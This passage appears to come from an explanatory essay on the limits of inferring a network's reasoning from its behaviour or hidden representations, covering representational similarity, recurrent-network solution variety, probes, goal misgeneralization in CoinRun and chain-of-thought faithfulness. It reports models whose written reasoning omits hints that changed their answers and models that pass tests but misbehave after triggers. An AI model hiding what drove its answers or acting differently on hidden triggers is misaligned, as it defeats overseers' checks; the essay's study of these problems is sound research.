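| R = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 1) |

In the first network's hidden layer, Q is equally far from P and R, but in the second network's, Q is 100 times closer to P than to R. A researcher who compared only the hidden layers might conclude that the second network treats P and Q as nearly the same, even though its output distinguishes them perfectly.

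In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the best solutions for two-layer linear networks. In one task, the items belonged to a hierarchy, like species in a family tree. Some solutions had hidden representations with no trace of the hierarchy, although they solved the task as well as any other. When the researchers moved at random among the solutions to two different tasks, a standard measure of similarity between hidden layers was sometimes statistically significant and sometimes not.

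Networks can compute the same function with dissimilar representations, or different functions with similar ones. This limits what both behaviour and decoding can show about a network's internal reasoning.

Braun and colleagues also found that networks robust to small random changes in their weights have to use representations that reflect the task. In the example, adding 0.01 to the output weight on the first hidden number changes the output for P by 0.01 in the first network and by 0.1 in the second. Neither robustness to noisy inputs nor low error on new data has the same effect. Training that favours robustness to weight changes may therefore make networks more alike internally than their outputs require, but checking this means changing the weights as well as the inputs.

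### Variety among recurrent networks

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) measured how much solutions varied across 3,400 recurrent networks, which update their hidden state at each step of a sequence. The networks learned four tasks, such as remembering a value across a delay or tracking a position from movements. Training on each task continued until the networks reached the same low error, so their scores gave little reason to expect their solutions to differ.

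Huang and Rajan compared the networks' weights, how their hidden states changed over time, and their answers on sequences twice as long as those in training. The table shows what made independently trained networks more alike or more different.

| Change | Hidden states over time | Answers on longer sequences | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | More alike | More different |
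| Training that reshapes the network's features more | More alike | More different | More different |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The first row gives some support for inferring reasoning from behaviour, because a demanding task leaves fewer ways to succeed. Huang and Rajan made some tasks harder by adding objectives, so this result is also relevant to using extra targets. But a task that narrows the range of solutions may still leave several, and the networks' weights became more varied.

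In the second row, networks whose hidden states changed in similar ways on the training task gave more varied answers on longer sequences. Huang and Rajan suspect that these networks had adapted too closely to the training task. Researchers who examine only the internals therefore can't assume that networks with similar activity on familiar inputs will behave similarly on new ones.

### What a performance threshold hides

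A network's behaviour also does not fully show when it acquires an ability. Researchers often date an ability to the moment test accuracy crosses a threshold. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) tested this practice on a transformer with 30 million weights that applies the same block of layers repeatedly before answering.

The networks answered questions about an artificial world by following chains of relations. For example, "Who is the teacher of Ann's neighbour?" would be a two-step question. Training moved on to longer chains once accuracy on new questions exceeded 95%. One network received the questions as abstract symbols, and another received them as English-like sentences.

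| Stage | Epochs needed with symbols | Epochs needed with sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 70 | 13,055 |
| Four steps | 6 | 8 |

Both networks crossed the same threshold for three-step questions, but one took about 187 times as long. Saying only that each had "learned three-step reasoning" would leave out this difference.

The sentence network then learned four-step questions in only eight epochs, although its accuracy on them during the long previous stage had never risen above 3 out of 40 and had ended at zero. This quick learning does not establish that the previous stage had built a general method for following chains. Lam-Muir concludes that the behaviour cannot show whether the network already had an unexpressed ability, reused something from the earlier stage or learned quickly for another reason.

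Lam-Muir also trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the network's activations on questions the network could not yet answer. Guessing at random among the 40 possible answers would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Measure | Symbols | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Baseline based on how common each answer is | 4.6% | 4.8% |

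The networks therefore encoded some information about the answers before they could give them. The effect was weak, especially for sentences, where the probe beat the frequency baseline by less than one percentage point. The probes made correct predictions for only 21 of the 40 answers with symbols and 16 with sentences. The results also don't show that the networks used the information.

The next step would be to track the probe's accuracy during training, but the study's design made this impossible. The probes could include a question only while the network was still getting it wrong, so questions left the sample as the network learned them. A change in accuracy might therefore reflect the changing mix of questions instead of a change in what the network encoded about any one of them. Lam-Muir looked for a large enough fixed set of questions that remained in the sample across successive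 measurements, found none, and did not plot accuracy over training.

The study has other limitations, most of which Lam-Muir acknowledges. It covers one artificial world and one type of network. The symbols and sentences differed in vocabulary, grammar, word order and length, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the delay. The study also used only one network for each format, so it cannot show how much of the contrast was due to chance.

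### Goals inferred from conduct

People often make the same inference about agents, except that they infer a goal instead of a rule. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level.

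During training, the agent avoided obstacles and reached the coin, as it would if its goal were to get coins. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still play the game well, but "get the coin" was the wrong description of its goal.

The coin and the end of the level were redundant cues in training, so moving the coin was a conflict test. The result rules out "always get the coin" but leaves several alternatives. "Reach the end wall" and "keep moving right" would produce the same behaviour in most levels. The agent may also have had no internal representation of a goal, only a set of responses to what was on the screen. Telling these possibilities apart would require further tests, such as levels where the end is on the left, and interventions on the activations thought to represent the goal.

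### Stated reasoning in language models

A language model can explain its reasoning in words, but the explanation is also an output, so the same problem applies. The network could use one computation to produce the answer and another to produce the explanation, as in the discussion of explanations as extra targets.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. If the hint caused a model to switch to that answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

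The models therefore used the hint, but their explanations usually left it out. The percentages apply to early 2025 models and to hints chosen for the experiment, so they are not estimates for current models. But they show that a plausible explanation can omit a cue that affected the answer. The experiment detected the omission by changing the input, not by judging whether the reasoning sounded convincing.

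Some newer models carry out intermediate steps in their activations instead of in words, which makes the steps harder to check. Lam-Muir describes two studies of such models. Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the steps of a model doing arithmetic. They found limited evidence of a readable chain of reasoning, and their results depended heavily on the layer and decoding method they used. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) altered inputs and activations at successive stages of training and found that the faithfulness of the hidden reasoning varied from stage to stage.

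### When broad behavioural tests are enough

A reasonable reply to these objections is that behaviour can exclude many rules if the tests are broad and varied. If a network follows a rule that disagrees with R on a share d of the test inputs, the chance that n random tests all fail to reveal the difference is (1 − d)^n.

| Share of inputs on which the rules disagree | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
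|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Below 0.001% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A few dozen tests are enough to exclude rules that often disagree with R, but rules that disagree only on rare inputs can pass a thousand. If a rule agrees with R on every test of a given kind, more tests of that kind will never exclude it, so variety matters more than the number of tests. In CoinRun, a few levels with the coin elsewhere would have helped show whether the agent was seeking the coin or the end of the level, which a million more levels with the coin at the end could not do.

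Behavioural tests are enough to estimate how often a network will give the right answer on inputs like the test inputs. If it passes all of 1,000 tests drawn at random from the inputs it will receive in use, its error rate on those inputs is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This is true whatever procedure the network uses, and for many purposes it is all a developer needs to know.

Researchers can establish which function a network computes by testing every input if there are few enough, as with the 3,481 additions or the multiplication table of a small group. If they have built the network from a known set of policies, as Barzdukas and colleagues did, a short conflict test can show which policy it is using because they already know all the candidates.

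Behavioural tests are not enough when the network will meet inputs that the testers did not sample or think of. For example, inoculated language models have passed standard tests but misbehaved after certain triggers. Behavioural tests alone also cannot establish the steps a network uses to reach its answers, because networks that use different steps can give the same answer to every input. A claim about the steps needs interventions on the activations, and the bracket study suggests running these on inputs where the candidate rules disagree.
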